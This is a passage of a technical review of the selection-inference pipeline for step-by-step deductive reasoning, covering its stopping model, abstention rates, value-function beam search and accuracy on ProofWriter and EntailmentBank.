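Another remedy is to take inference away from the language model. In *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), trained models pick premises for syllogisms (arguments such as "all A are B, all B are C, so all A are C"), and a symbolic prover, a conventional program that applies logical rules, constructs the proof. The prover can still find a proof if the models pick an unnecessary premise, but not if they miss a necessary one. Such a program would derive nothing from the Erin selection. This approach would suit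 ProofWriter, whose sentences are easy to translate into logic, but it would be much harder to apply to EntailmentBank, where many steps rely on a loose reading of everyday English.

### Errors stay in the context

The loop adds a statement at every step and never removes one. A false conclusion therefore remains available for every later selection, and the inference module treats it like any other premise. Each later step can then be logically valid and still lead to a false answer.

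Whether a false conclusion affects later steps depends on whether the selection module selects it. One EntailmentBank problem asks which of four behaviours is not instinctive. The context included the statement that doing chores is a learned characteristic. In its first step, the pipeline of Creswell and Shanahan combined this with the statement that inherited characteristics are the opposite of learned ones, and concluded that doing chores is an inherited characteristic. Adding this conclusion to the context created a contradiction, but the pipeline never selected the false statement, and four steps later it correctly answered that a horse pulling a plough is not instinctive.

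In the problem about the sun and the earth, the next selection combined the pipeline's false conclusion with the premise that the earth revolves around the sun, and the inference module wrote that the earth takes one solar year to revolve around the sun. This corrected the mistake, but not by deduction, because the selected statements contradict each other. The module may have drawn on knowledge from training. That helped here, but it also shows that withholding the question does not keep outside knowledge out of an inference.

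A step can also be sound but useless. One bAbI problem asks for the colour of Greg, a lion. The prompted pipeline first inferred from Julius, a grey swan, that swans are often grey, and then inferred from Brian, a white lion, that lions are often white. Creswell and colleagues present this as recovery from an error, and the second inference is the right one to make. But the pipeline had only two steps, and the second was meant to apply the rule to Greg, so the rule was never applied. The program scores bAbI answers by taking the last word of the last inference, which happened to be "white".

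Some runs do not recover. When the later pipeline was asked for the main function of a tree's trunk, it began with a fact about cell walls and inferred that the cell wall supports the plant. It then repeatedly combined this conclusion with a fact about bark until it ran out of steps, although the two statements it needed were in the context throughout.

Creswell and colleagues suggest that a person reading the trace could replace a wrong inference and rerun the steps after it. They also call for verifiers to check inferences before they enter the context. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) addresses the same problem in chains of thought, where errors also accumulate from one step to the next.

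### Do errors simply add up?

Creswell and Shanahan's fine-tuned pipeline lost more accuracy on long problems than independent, equally likely errors at each step would predict. With the halter but without beam search, they report that it answered 98.3% of depth-one questions correctly and 38.4% of depth-five questions. If each step had succeeded independently 98.3% of the time, all five steps would have succeeded on 0.983⁵ = 91.8% of the depth-five questions.

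| Depth | Predicted from depth one | Reported | Success rate per step that would explain the reported figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 94.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 95.0% | 82.4% | 93.8% |
| 5 | 91.8% | 38.4% | 82.6% |

The prediction is already too high at depth two, and by depth five it is far too high. Branching proofs can need more steps than their depth suggests, but that is not enough to explain the gap, because at 98.3% per step, accuracy would take about 56 steps to fall to 38.4%.

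The inference module's measured errors cannot explain it either. At 99.9% accuracy per step, five consecutive inferences would all be correct 99.5% of the time. The halter adds almost no error, since it answered at least 99.9% of questions correctly when given the reference proofs. That leaves selection as the explanation, including incorrect inferences caused by bad selections.

The calculation assumes that every step has the same success rate and that the steps are independent. Both assumptions look wrong, because early selections in deep problems are harder than late ones, and one repeated step makes another more likely.

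Most of the failures at depth five were unfinished proofs. When Creswell and Shanahan left out the questions on which the pipeline ran out of steps, accuracy was nearly perfect at every depth. On this dataset, wasted steps caused far more failures than false conclusions did. However, a trace like Erin's would count as a success under answer accuracy, so these figures are weak evidence of how many finished proofs were valid.

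## Deciding when to stop and what to answer

The selection-inference loop has no rule for when to stop. On the Harry problem, it could infer "Harry is quiet" at the third step and then infer "Harry is white" at the fourth. A complete pipeline needs a stopping rule and a way to turn an inference into an answer.

### A fixed number of steps

*Selection-Inference* left the stopping rule for future work. Creswell and colleagues ran their pipeline for a preset number of steps. On ProofWriter, this was the depth of the problem, except that problems of depth zero, where the premises already contain the statement or its negation, got one step.

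The program then compared the inferences with the statement in the question, and answered "True" if any inference matched and "False" otherwise. Taken literally, this rule can give the correct answer even when the proof is unfinished. In the failed lion trace, the pipeline repeated a step and never inferred that the lion visits the mouse. But none of its inferences matched "The lion does not visit the mouse", so the rule gives "False", which is correct. A pipeline that inferred nothing useful would still get every false statement right, and about half of the statements are false.

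Accuracy rose when the researchers allowed more inference steps than the problem's depth, especially on depth-one problems. The scoring rule may account for some of this gain, because each extra inference is another chance to match a true statement, and valid inferences never match a false one.

Outside a benchmark, nobody knows a proof's depth in advance, because finding the depth means finding the proof. A pipeline with too few preset steps can't finish the proof, while one with too many wastes computation and may lose an answer it has already found. On bAbI, for example, only the last inference counts, so an unnecessary step can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

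For true-or-false questions, the program can stop as soon as an inference matches the statement or its negation. ProofWriter's sentences are so uniform that a plain text comparison would be enough to find a match. Multiple-choice questions are harder because the conclusion rarely has the same wording as the correct option, so the program needs some way to judge whether an inference answers the question.

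### The two-stage halter

Creswell and Shanahan fine-tuned a model, the halter, to make this judgement. The program calls it after every step, with up to two prompts:

1. The first prompt contains the question and the latest inference, and ends with "Do you know the answer?" If the halter returns "No", the program runs another step.
2. If it returns "Yes", the second prompt gives the inference and the answer options, and asks which option most closely matches the inference. The program returns that option as the answer.

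One science question asks whether a longitudinal wave can travel through solids only, through liquids only, through gas, liquids and solids, or through gas and a vacuum only. Given the inference "longitudinal waves can travel through gas, liquids, and solids", the halter returned "Yes" to the first prompt. To answer the second prompt, it then only had to find the option that repeats the inference.

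The second prompt and the inference module's input both leave out the question, because a language model can answer many school science questions from memory and Creswell and Shanahan wanted the answer to come from the trace. The first prompt includes the question, but the halter can only respond with "Yes" or "No".

On ProofWriter, one prompt does both jobs. It contains the inference and the question, and the halter returns "True", "False" or "Unknown". Including the question is safe here because the dataset pairs every statement with its negation, so a model that ignored the inference would be right only half the time. On the Harry problem, the calls should go as follows:

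| Step | Latest inference | Halter returns | Program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harry is nice | Unknown | Runs another step |
| 2 | Harry is round | Unknown | Runs another step |
| 3 | Harry is quiet | False | Stops and answers "False" |

The halter checks only the latest inference, so a decisive inference that it misses is not checked again unless the pipeline draws it again. *LogicTree* (2025) describes a similar check that uses a prompted model, but also applies it to the given facts, so it can settle a depth-zero question without drawing any inference.

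### Learning to stop from reference proofs

The halter's training data comes from the same reference proofs as the data for selection and inference. Each step of a proof gives one example of the first prompt, with the target "No" for intermediate steps and "Yes" for the last. Each problem also gives one example of the second prompt, with the correct option as the target, so a three-step science problem gives four examples. ProofWriter uses a single prompt, with the target "Unknown" for intermediate steps and "True" or "False" for the last. The table above therefore also shows the three training examples that Harry's proof would provide.

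These targets depend on an inference's position in the proof, which is not quite the same as whether it answers the question. In one problem, the question is why a rolling rubber ball eventually stops, and the options are electricity, conductivity, friction and magnetism. For the inference "friction will occur between the rubber ball and the surface", the target is "No" because the reference proof continues. Most people would have chosen friction at that point. The halter returned "No", as it was trained to do, which adds at least one more step and another chance of error.

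However, the halter can stop before the trace is as long as the reference proof. For another question, about which group of animals is well adapted to a forest, the reference proof takes five steps to cover squirrels, deer and woodpeckers. The pipeline stopped after two steps, having inferred only that "a deer and a squirrel adapt to their environment", and chose the correct group. Stopping early was sensible because no other option contained either animal, although the trace does not prove that woodpeckers are well adapted to a forest.

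A newer method labels points in a solution by the model's answers instead of by position. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) cut a model's completed solutions at many points and prompted the model for an answer at each one. It labelled a point "stop" if the answer there and at every later point agreed with the final answer, and "continue" otherwise. After training on these labels, a 4-billion-parameter model used 40% fewer tokens on a set of maths problems and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

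A halter could learn from similar labels. The inference about the rubber ball would get a "Yes" if the second prompt already returned "friction" and kept doing so at later steps. Training the halter would also no longer require reference proofs, but it could learn to stop on any stable answer, including a wrong one.

### Choosing the wrong option

Creswell and Shanahan tested the halter separately by giving it the reference proofs from the test set. It made almost no errors on ProofWriter, but on EntailmentBankQA it was right only 88.8% of the time. They built this dataset by combining EntailmentBank's proofs with the corresponding multiple-choice questions. The Task 1 version supplies only the facts the proof needs, and the Task 2 version adds distractors.

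The 88.8% is the score with perfect selections and inferences, so it is effectively a ceiling for the whole pipeline on these questions. The pipeline could still exceed it if it happened to word a conclusion more like the correct option than the reference proof does. Creswell and Shanahan do not report how many errors came from each prompt, but their printed examples include several where the pipeline reached a useful conclusion and the halter then chose the wrong option.

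The clearest example is a question about how to categorise wave energy and tidal energy. The pipeline inferred in one step that "wave energy and tidal energy are both renewable resources". The correct option was "Both are renewable", but the halter returned "Wave energy is renewable". That exact wording is not among the printed options, so either the list contains a mistake or the halter wrote its own option.

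The missing question may have contributed to this error. "Both are renewable" makes sense only with the question, which specifies what "both" refers to. The halter's answer names wave energy and shares more words with the inference. Leaving out the question makes it harder to answer from memory, but it also makes some correct options harder to recognise.

Another question is why fanning a wood fire makes it burn hotter. The correct option is that fanning "adds more oxygen needed for burning". At its third step, the pipeline inferred almost the same thing, that fanning increases the amount of oxygen exposed to the fire. It repeated this inference at the fourth step, and at the fifth it inferred that fanning makes the fire burn more quickly. The second prompt contained only this last inference, and the halter chose "provides the energy needed to keep the fire going". Stopping at the third step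 would probably have given the right answer.

Leaving out the question doesn't fully prevent the halter from using outside knowledge either. One problem was to identify the type of air mass that forms over the ocean near the equator. The last inference was that "the air mass formed close to the ocean would be warm", which fits both "moist and warm" and "dry and warm". The halter correctly chose "moist and warm". The inference doesn't mention moisture, so the halter either guessed or used outside knowledge that air near an ocean tends to be moist.

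### Questions left unanswered

The second system still has a step limit, but only as a maximum. If the halter has not accepted any inference by the last step, the program returns "Unknown", as it did in the failed trace about the tree trunk, instead of guessing.

On the questions the pipeline answered, its accuracy was nearly perfect on ProofWriter, 87.5% on EntailmentBankQA Task 1 and 83.7% on Task 2. The Task 1 figure is close to the halter's 88.8% on reference proofs, so the halter may well cause many of the remaining Task 1 errors.

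These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many questions went unanswered. Creswell and Shanahan do not give that number in their text, but we can estimate it, since an "Unknown" counts as an error in the overall accuracy:

overall accuracy = share answered × accuracy on answered questions

On ProofWriter, accuracy on answered questions is close to 100%, so the share of questions answered roughly equals the overall accuracy, which was 78.3% without beam search and 88.1% with it. The pipeline therefore left about 22% of questions unanswered without beam search and about 12% with it. Creswell and Shanahan do not specify which version their accuracy figures for answered questions describe, so the table gives estimates for both.

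| Questions | Unanswered without search | Unanswered with search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofWriter, depth 1 | 2% | 1% |
| ProofWriter, depth 2 | 6% | 2% |
| ProofWriter, depth 3 | 18% | 8% |
| ProofWriter, depth 5 | 62% | 37% |
| EntailmentBankQA, Task 1 | 17% | 5% |
| EntailmentBankQA, Task 2 | 33% | 13% |

The EntailmentBankQA estimates are rougher because they assume that both versions were equally accurate on the questions they answered.

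The near-perfect accuracy at depth five therefore applies to a minority of the questions, or to a little under two thirds of them with search. The unanswered questions also explain how the version without search could score 38.4% on true-or-false questions, which is worse than guessing. If the program had guessed at random whenever the pipeline ran out of steps, the score would have been about 69%.

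Abstaining works so well on ProofWriter because the halter needs an inference about exactly the right individual and property. When the reasoning goes wrong, it usually produces an irrelevant inference, which the halter rejects. On the science questions, an inference only has to resemble one of the answer options, so bad reasoning can more easily lead to a wrong answer.

Current models also tend to leave deduction questions undecided rather than give the opposite of the correct answer. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, had five models write a complete proof and then answer "True", "False" or "Uncertain". On questions with a definite answer, the models chose "Uncertain" 18.7% of the time on ProofWriter and 47.4% of the time on ProverQA, a harder dataset. They gave the opposite answer at most 3.1% of the time.

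The cause seems different, though. The 2022 pipeline kept going until it ran out of steps, whereas these models tended to write valid steps and then stop too soon. Canoğlu and Qara gave the unresolved problems to a theorem prover, along with the steps it had already verified, and this settled 77% of the wrong abstentions on ProofWriter. The same backup could help a selection-inference pipeline that runs out of steps. However, the prover did slightly better on ProofWriter without the models' steps, so it might make the pipeline unnecessary there.

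A program can also return an answer in every case. Zheng and Chen (2026), in *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models*, stop a model's reasoning once the model gives one of the answer options a high enough probability. If the model reaches its token limit first, the program returns the most probable option anyway. This makes sense when a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. Creswell and Shanahan instead had in mind a user who would rather have fewer answers and be able to trust them.

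Their design also makes abstention the default, because the program does not ask for an answer until the halter has returned "Yes". Models without such a check abstain less reliably. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining even though it improved their answers. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that detect missing information but answer anyway. Its remedy resembles the halter's first prompt, but the model checks only once, before it starts solving, whether the question is answerable.

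### What "Unknown" means

The pipeline's "Unknown" means only that the pipeline did not find an answer within the step limit. ProofWriter's own label instead marks open questions, such as whether Harry is red. Creswell and Shanahan had removed the open questions, so every "Unknown" in their ProofWriter results was a failure to find an existing proof.

If they had kept those questions, the pipeline could have got many of them right without a thorough search. It would return "Unknown" for "Harry is red" whether it had searched thoroughly or repeated the same step until the limit. Kazemi and colleagues did include such questions when they tested their version of the prompted pipeline, so its "Unknown" could be a correct answer or one of the repetitive failures described earlier. A program has to derive everything that follows from the premises to establish that a question is open, as the iterative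 ProofWriter system does. The prompted pipeline doesn't always run out of steps even when a proof is impossible. When Creswell and Shanahan withheld the facts, their pipeline returned "Unknown" for only 69.7% of the questions.

Offering "Unknown" as an option can itself change how a model answers. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models true-or-false deduction questions that all had definite answers. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. When asked again without the third option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had abstained.

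This would be a concern if the ProofWriter halter were a prompted general model, because "Unknown" would be an option after every step. The fine-tuned halter does not seem to have this problem, at least on reference proofs, where it almost never missed the decisive inference.

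## Searching over chains of steps with a learned value function

The halter detects when a proof is finished, but it can't correct a run that has gone wrong. In the failed trace about the tree trunk, the pipeline had only one line of reasoning and kept extending it until it ran out of steps. Creswell and colleagues listed the lack of a good way to filter traces as a limitation of their first system. Creswell and Shanahan addressed this with a beam search guided by the value function.

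### From one trace to a tree

The selection module samples its output, so running it twice on the same context can produce two different selections. Each selection leads to its own inference, and so to a different context for the next step. The possible traces form a tree, with the original context at the root and one step along each branch.

The Harry problem has only two valid first steps, one showing that Harry is nice and the other that Bob is nice. But the module can sample selections that prove nothing, and at later steps it can repeat itself. If the program samples three selections at each step, a five-step problem has 3⁵ = 243 possible traces, and building them all takes 363 steps. Beam search avoids most of this work by keeping only a fixed number of partial traces after each round.

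### The score

The value function is another 7-billion-parameter language model. Its input contains the context, the question and the trace so far, followed by the words "The above reasoning steps are". Training teaches the model to complete this sentence with "correct" or "incorrect", and the score is the log-probability of the first option:

value(trace) = log *p*("correct" | context, question, trace)

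A 100% probability that the trace is correct gives a score of 0, 50% gives −0.69, and 1% gives −4.6. Creswell and Shanahan assume that the probabilities of the two words add up to almost 100%, which is reasonable for a model trained on only these two completions.

In reinforcement learning, a value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given position. This one is instead trained on labels that describe the latest step, not whether the trace went on to reach the right answer.

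Unlike the inference module, the value function receives the question, which it needs to judge whether a step is useful. "Bob is nice", for example, is useless if the question is about Harry. The value function adds no text to the trace, so it can't insert an answer as EntailmentWriter did, but it influences which inferences the search keeps. If the inference module draws an invalid conclusion that suits the question, the search may keep it over a valid one that doesn't. Search therefore weakens the protection that comes from hiding the question from the inference module, but doesn't remove it.

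### Making correct and incorrect examples

The positive training examples are the beginnings of reference proofs. A three-step proof gives three examples: the first step, the first two steps and the whole proof. To make a negative example, Creswell and Shanahan replace one of the supporting statements in a positive example with a random statement from the context, then run the inference module on the altered selection.

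For the first step of the Harry problem, the program might replace "Harry is young" with "Bob is red". The inference module would then receive "Young people are nice. We know that Bob is red. Therefore," and would probably output "Bob is nice". This is true, because Bob is red and big, but it doesn't follow from the selection, so "incorrect" is the right label.

The method is cheap because it needs only the reference proofs. Creswell and Shanahan contrast it with an earlier dataset of valid and invalid reasoning about school science. That dataset was expensive to collect and contained only shallow traces without intermediate conclusions.

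However, many of the negative examples are too easy to reject. In the Harry problem, eight of the ten possible replacements for "Harry is young" are rules, so the selection has a rule where a fact should be. Creswell and Shanahan print a negative example of this kind, the earlier one about the bald eagle, and call its mistake "very easy to see". A model can learn to reject such selections by their form, without checking whether the facts satisfy the rule.

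In both negative examples printed in the paper, the altered step is the last one. If this is typical, the model's training data included few or no traces in which a good step follows a bad one.

### Two meanings of "correct"

Creswell and Shanahan define a step as correct if it is logically valid and also lies on the shortest reference path to the answer. Every other step is incorrect. Here is how the definition applies to three possible first steps in the Harry problem:

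| Selection and inference | Valid | On the reference path | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young people are nice (4), Harry is young (1): Harry is nice | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Red, big people are nice (6), Bob is red (2), Bob is big (3): Bob is nice | Yes | No | Incorrect |
| If someone is young and red then they are white (11), Harry is young (1): Harry is white | No | No | Incorrect |

The second step is sound but irrelevant and the third is a logical mistake, but both get the same label. A step from an alternative proof also gets this label if the dataset uses a different proof as its reference.

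One of the printed training examples shows this. The question asks which resource causes the most pollution, and the answer is coal. The last step of the reference proof combines the fact that burning coal pollutes the air with the fact that using coal usually requires burning it. The program replaced the first fact with the statement that power stations burn coal to produce electricity. The inference module then concluded that using coal to produce electricity usually requires burning coal, which is a good inference but is labelled "incorrect".

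The combined label makes sense for guiding a search because the program can keep only a few traces, and one that proves irrelevant facts about Bob takes up a place just as an invalid one does. The score is much less useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a trace, because a low value could mean either a logical error or harmless but irrelevant steps.

The labels don't follow the definition exactly either, because the repeated steps in ProofWriter's reference proofs also get the label "correct".

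### One round of the search

Let *P* be the number of candidate steps that the program generates for each trace, and *B* the number of traces that it keeps. The search works as follows:

1. Start with an empty trace. Sample *P* selections and draw an inference from each.
2. Score the resulting one-step traces and keep the best *B*.
3. For each of these *B* traces, generate *P* possible next steps, which gives *B* × *P* longer traces.
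4. Score all of them, keep the best *B* overall, and return to step 3 until every remaining trace has halted.

Creswell and Shanahan do not give values for *P* and *B*, but state that *B* is at most *P*. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the same scheme on maths problems, keeping four traces and generating 4, 8 or 12 candidates for each.

Suppose that *P* = 3 and *B* = 2, and that the three candidates in the first round of the Harry problem are the ones in the table above. With illustrative scores of −0.05 for "Harry is nice", −1.61 for "Bob is nice" and −3.51 for "Harry is white", the program keeps the first two. The second round then has six candidates. These scores are also illustrative:

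| Trace so far | Next inference | Type of step | Probability of "correct" | Score | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harry is nice | Harry is round | Valid and useful | 96% | −0.04 | Yes |
| Harry is nice | Harry is nice | Repeated | 55% | −0.60 | No |
| Harry is nice | Bob is nice | Valid detour | 15% | −1.90 | No |
| Bob is nice | Harry is nice | Valid and useful | 70% | −0.36 | Yes |
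| Bob is nice | Bob is round | Valid detour | 12% | −2.12 | No |
| Bob is nice | Harry is quiet | Invalid | 5% | −3.00 | No |

All the candidates in the table are ranked together, so both survivors could have come from the same trace. In the third round, the first survivor can reach "Harry is quiet", and the halter can then answer "False". The second is one step behind because of its detour, but it could still finish the proof if the first went wrong.

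A search with these settings generates 3 + 4 × 6 = 27 candidate steps for a five-step problem, while a single trace generates five. Each candidate requires a selection, an inference and a score.

### Does the value function help?

Creswell and Shanahan report separate accuracy figures for the inference module and the halter but not for the value function, so the best evidence that it works is indirect. Adding search raised the pipeline's accuracy on depth-five ProofWriter questions from 38.4% to 63.4%. With a value function trained on the science questions instead, accuracy on the same problems was 61.7%, so that function must have learned something that carries over between two very different kinds of text.

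The gain is mostly evidence that the value function helps select useful steps. On ProofWriter, the pipeline failed mainly by running out of steps, and the estimates in the previous section suggest that search left far fewer questions unanswered. A value function could achieve this by scoring steps higher when they move towards the answer, even if it were poor at detecting invalid ones.

The gain from search is also smaller than it could have been. Without search, the depth-five result corresponds to a success rate of about 82.6% per step. If the program drew two independent candidates for each step and always kept a good one when it had one, that rate would rise to 97%, and accuracy over five steps would be about 86%. The result with search corresponds to only about 91% per step. Perhaps the samples were too similar, or the value function often kept the wrong one. Some problems may also be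 so hard that nearly every sample fails.

### The highest and lowest scores

Creswell and Shanahan print the ten highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring ProofWriter traces from the complete pipeline with search. The highest scores range from −0.0000067 to −0.000012, which correspond to probabilities of 99.9993% and 99.9988%. The lowest score, −10.9, corresponds to a probability of *e*^−10.9, or 0.0018% (about one in 54,000), and the fifth-lowest, −10.0, corresponds to about one in 22,000.

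All 15 traces reached the correct answer. Comparing them with the reference proofs gives a strange result:

| Compared with the reference proof | Ten highest scores | Five lowest scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical | 3 | 4 |
| Valid, but with a repeated or unnecessary step | 4 | 0 |
| Contains an invalid step | 3 | 1 |

The three invalid traces in the top ten (examples 3, 6 and 9) each apply a rule that requires one individual to meet two conditions, but use facts about two different individuals. Example 9 is the one about liking the mouse and the rabbit. In example 3, the rule is that if something eats the cat and needs the dog, then the cat is cold, but the selected facts are that the tiger eats the cat and the cat needs the dog.

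Example 6 uses the rule that if something is green and needs the mouse, then the mouse eats the cow. The pipeline selected the facts that the dog is green and the bald eagle needs the mouse. The reference proof takes three steps to show that the bald eagle is also green, and the pipeline skipped them.

These traces reach the right answers because each invalid step uses the same rule as the reference proof and draws the same conclusion, but from the wrong facts. The value function may therefore have recognised a useful rule and conclusion without checking whether the facts satisfied the rule's conditions. The inference module seems to have the same weakness, which would explain why neither caught the error. Random substitution would rarely produce this mistake for training, since it would have to pick a fact with the right property but the wrong individual.

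Example 9 is the clearest failure of the three because its last step is the invalid one. In the other two, the last step follows from its selection. If the printed number is the score after the last step, it may reflect only that step, although the prompt asks about "the above reasoning steps". Even then, the earlier invalid steps must have scored well enough in their own rounds to stay in the beam.

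The value function was right about only one of the five lowest-ranked traces, Gary's, in which the selection left out that he is red. The other four are identical to their reference proofs. Each reuses its first rule in the last step to show that an animal does something to itself. In one, the rules are that kind things like the cow and that the cow is kind if anything likes it. The tiger is kind, so it likes the cow, which makes the cow kind. The first rule then applies again, and the cow likes itself. The value function may have scored these proofs low because reusing the rule resembles pointless repetition, or simply because the conclusion is odd.

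The program keeps the best traces available, however low they score, so even a trace with a one-in-54,000 score can stay in the search. The problem about the cow has only two rules and four facts, so the program may have had few alternatives. Anyone who used the same score as a cut-off for trusting traces would reject these four proofs and accept the three invalid ones.

### How much the ranked traces can tell us

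The 15 traces show that a trace with a very high score can be invalid and that one with a very low score can be free of errors, but they are too few to estimate how often either happens. They also come from only 12 rule bases, because three of the rule bases appear twice with opposite questions.

The way these traces were chosen matters even more than their number. They are the extremes of the ranking, where any peculiarity of the model is most visible. They also all come from chains that the search kept, so the list leaves out every bad step that the value function rejected. The bottom of the ranking therefore makes the function's judgement look worse than it generally is. The search also compares only candidates for the same problem, so a model could rank them well even if its scores were not comparable between problems.

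The science traces suggest similar problems, though with less extreme scores. The trace about fanning a fire takes five steps to prove what the reference proof shows in one, and it concludes that fanning increases the amount of "burning woodchips", although the context doesn't mention woodchips. Its score of −0.023 still corresponds to a probability of 97.7%. Another trace began by calling chores an inherited characteristic, and despite this error it scored −0.049, or 95.2%.

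### Better labels for step scorers

Many later systems also score reasoning step by step, and researchers now usually call the scorer a process reward model. *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning* (Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2023) described an early alternative that needed no training. It prompted the same model that wrote a step to judge it in a multiple-choice question, then combined the probability the model gave to the step being correct with the probability of writing the step. With Codex, an OpenAI model that solved the problems by writing short programs, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 72.0% to 80.2%, but token use rose from about 300 to 27,700 per problem.

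Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, trained a verifier to judge whether a step follows from what came before. They also began with artificial errors, such as swapped numbers and steps from unrelated problems, but then added a second stage. A language model wrote ten candidate steps, and the verifier from the first stage picked out a likely mistake to use as a new negative example. Searching with this verifier raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 22.0% to 31.2%. On a test of tracking a coin through a series of flips, the same model's accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.6%, although a 70-billion-parameter model gained nine points.

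The same idea would suit the 2022 pipeline. Its failed selections would make more realistic negative examples than random substitutions, and on ProofWriter a logic program could label them. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did much the same with other datasets in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. Language models wrote solutions in formal logic, and Z3, an automated solver, checked whether each step followed from the premises it used. This check would reject the invalid steps in examples 3, 6 and 9, but it would accept valid steps that the proof doesn't need, because it tests only validity.

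Kamoi and colleagues then used the trained scorers to pick the best of seven solutions to each problem. Average accuracy on two logic benchmarks was 50.6% with one model and 56.6% with another, up from 48.9% and 54.2% when the same models scored solutions without the training. Neither gain was statistically significant. The scorers improved much more at finding wrong steps in maths solutions, so better judgement of steps doesn't always lead to many more correct answers.

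Another way to label a step, which Kamoi and colleagues describe as widely used, is to have a model continue from it several times and count how often it reaches the right answer. This method would be a poor fit here because it would tend to reward the invalid steps in the top ten, which all led to right answers.

### Combining the scores and separating their meanings

Later systems also differ in how they score a whole trace. The 2022 search uses only the latest step's score, while Zhu and colleagues multiply the scores of all the steps. Kamoi and colleagues take the lowest score, as does *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), which also trains its scorer to produce one of two label words. Suppose three steps have probabilities of 99%, 5% and 99%. The latest score is 99%, the product is 4.9% and the minimum is 5%. With either of the later methods, an early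 error would still lower the score of a trace that ends with a good step, provided that the scorer gave the faulty step a low probability.

Other work separates whether a step is valid from whether it makes progress, which the 2022 label combines. *LeanProgress* (2025) trains a model to predict how many steps remain in a proof written in Lean. Lean checks whether each step is valid, so the model only has to judge progress. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses a theorem prover to check first whether the premises imply each step, and then whether the steps that pass include a complete path to the conclusion. A repeated step would pass the first check but add nothing to the path. Because the first check uses all the premises, it would also accept the true conclusion that the mouse is red, even though the facts selected for that step don't prove it.

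Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, tested the separation on ProofWriter. They trained small Llama models to write complete proofs, using rewards that a program calculated from each problem's logic. One reward depended only on whether the proof was valid. The others gave nothing for invalid proofs and gave valid proofs more if they were efficient, measured for example by the number of steps. The reward for validity alone produced the most accurate models. The others produced more efficient proofs but somewhat lower accuracy, even though the labels were perfect.

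There is also some evidence against learned step scores in deduction. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the many kinds of step reward it tried, including scores from a language model judge, helped on either of its two datasets. Those rewards were used to train a model rather than to guide a search, so the result doesn't contradict the 2022 gains, but it does suggest that useful step scores are hard to design.

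Search also risks relying on an inaccurate scorer, a problem that *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) studies in maths. Generating more candidates makes the program more likely to find a good step, but also more likely to find a bad one that the scorer overrates. A formal check avoids this problem when judging whether a step is valid. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) has a model write its reasoning in a structured form, translates each step for a prover such as Z3 or Lean, and bases the training reward on the prover's result. ProofWriter's sentences would be easy to translate in this way, so the value function would only have to judge whether a valid step is useful.

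## Accuracy on generated rule bases

Search raised the pipeline's accuracy on depth-five problems by 25 points, but this gain doesn't show whether splitting each step into selection and inference improves answers. To measure the effect of the split, we need to compare the pipeline with systems that attempted the same questions without splitting the steps.

### The prompted comparison

Creswell and colleagues made the first such comparison, using a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and five worked examples per prompt. The ten tasks were five from bAbI and five sets of ProofWriter problems, at depths zero, one, two, three and five. As baselines, the same model answered the questions directly and with chain-of-thought prompts, whose examples contained the same reasoning as the pipeline's. A 280-billion-parameter model provided a second set of baselines. The table shows average accuracy in the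 ICLR version.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer, written by the model | 2.94% | 33.84% |
| Chain of thought | 41.32% | 44.03% |
| Selection-inference | 58.75% | – |
| Direct answer, multiple choice | 59.21% | 52.94% |

On the first three rows, the pipeline looks very good. It beats a chain of thought from the same model by 17 points and one from a model 40 times larger by almost 15. (The paper's introduction describes the pipeline as almost tripling the score of direct answering and almost doubling that of the chain of thought. The averages in the table give factors of 20 and 1.4 instead.)

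In the last row, however, where the small model only had to choose among the possible answers, it did as well without the pipeline as with it.

### Scores below guessing

The 2.94% comes from a strict scoring rule. The scoring program took the first sentence of the model's output, ignored capitalization and all non-letter characters, and required an exact match with the reference answer. If the reference answer was "garden", then "John is in the garden" was marked wrong. The pipeline also writes whole sentences on bAbI, but there the program took the last word as the pipeline's answer.

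Each ProofWriter question has two possible answers, so a model that always wrote "true" would get about half of them right. The small model scored 0.34% with direct answers and 15.73% with a chain of thought, and the large one scored 31.58% and 21.12%. Poor reasoning can't explain scores this low, so the models must usually have written something that the scoring program didn't recognise as an answer.

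Multiple choice avoids the problem. The program computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one. Creswell and colleagues report 57.31% for the small model answering directly under this rule in the preprint, and 59.21% in the ICLR version. The pipeline scores 58.75% in both. Both versions describe direct answering as "significantly worse" than the pipeline, with a p-value of 0.012, even though direct answering scores higher in the ICLR version.

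That can't be right in the ICLR version, because direct answering is half a point ahead. Most likely the authors updated the accuracy and left the old sentence in place. The appendix on significance only names the test, a two-sided z-test for proportions. The p-value is possible for the preprint, where a gap of 1.44 points would produce it if each method had answered about 15,000 questions. With that many questions, the ICLR gap would have a p-value of about 0.4, so the difference between the two methods would not be significant.

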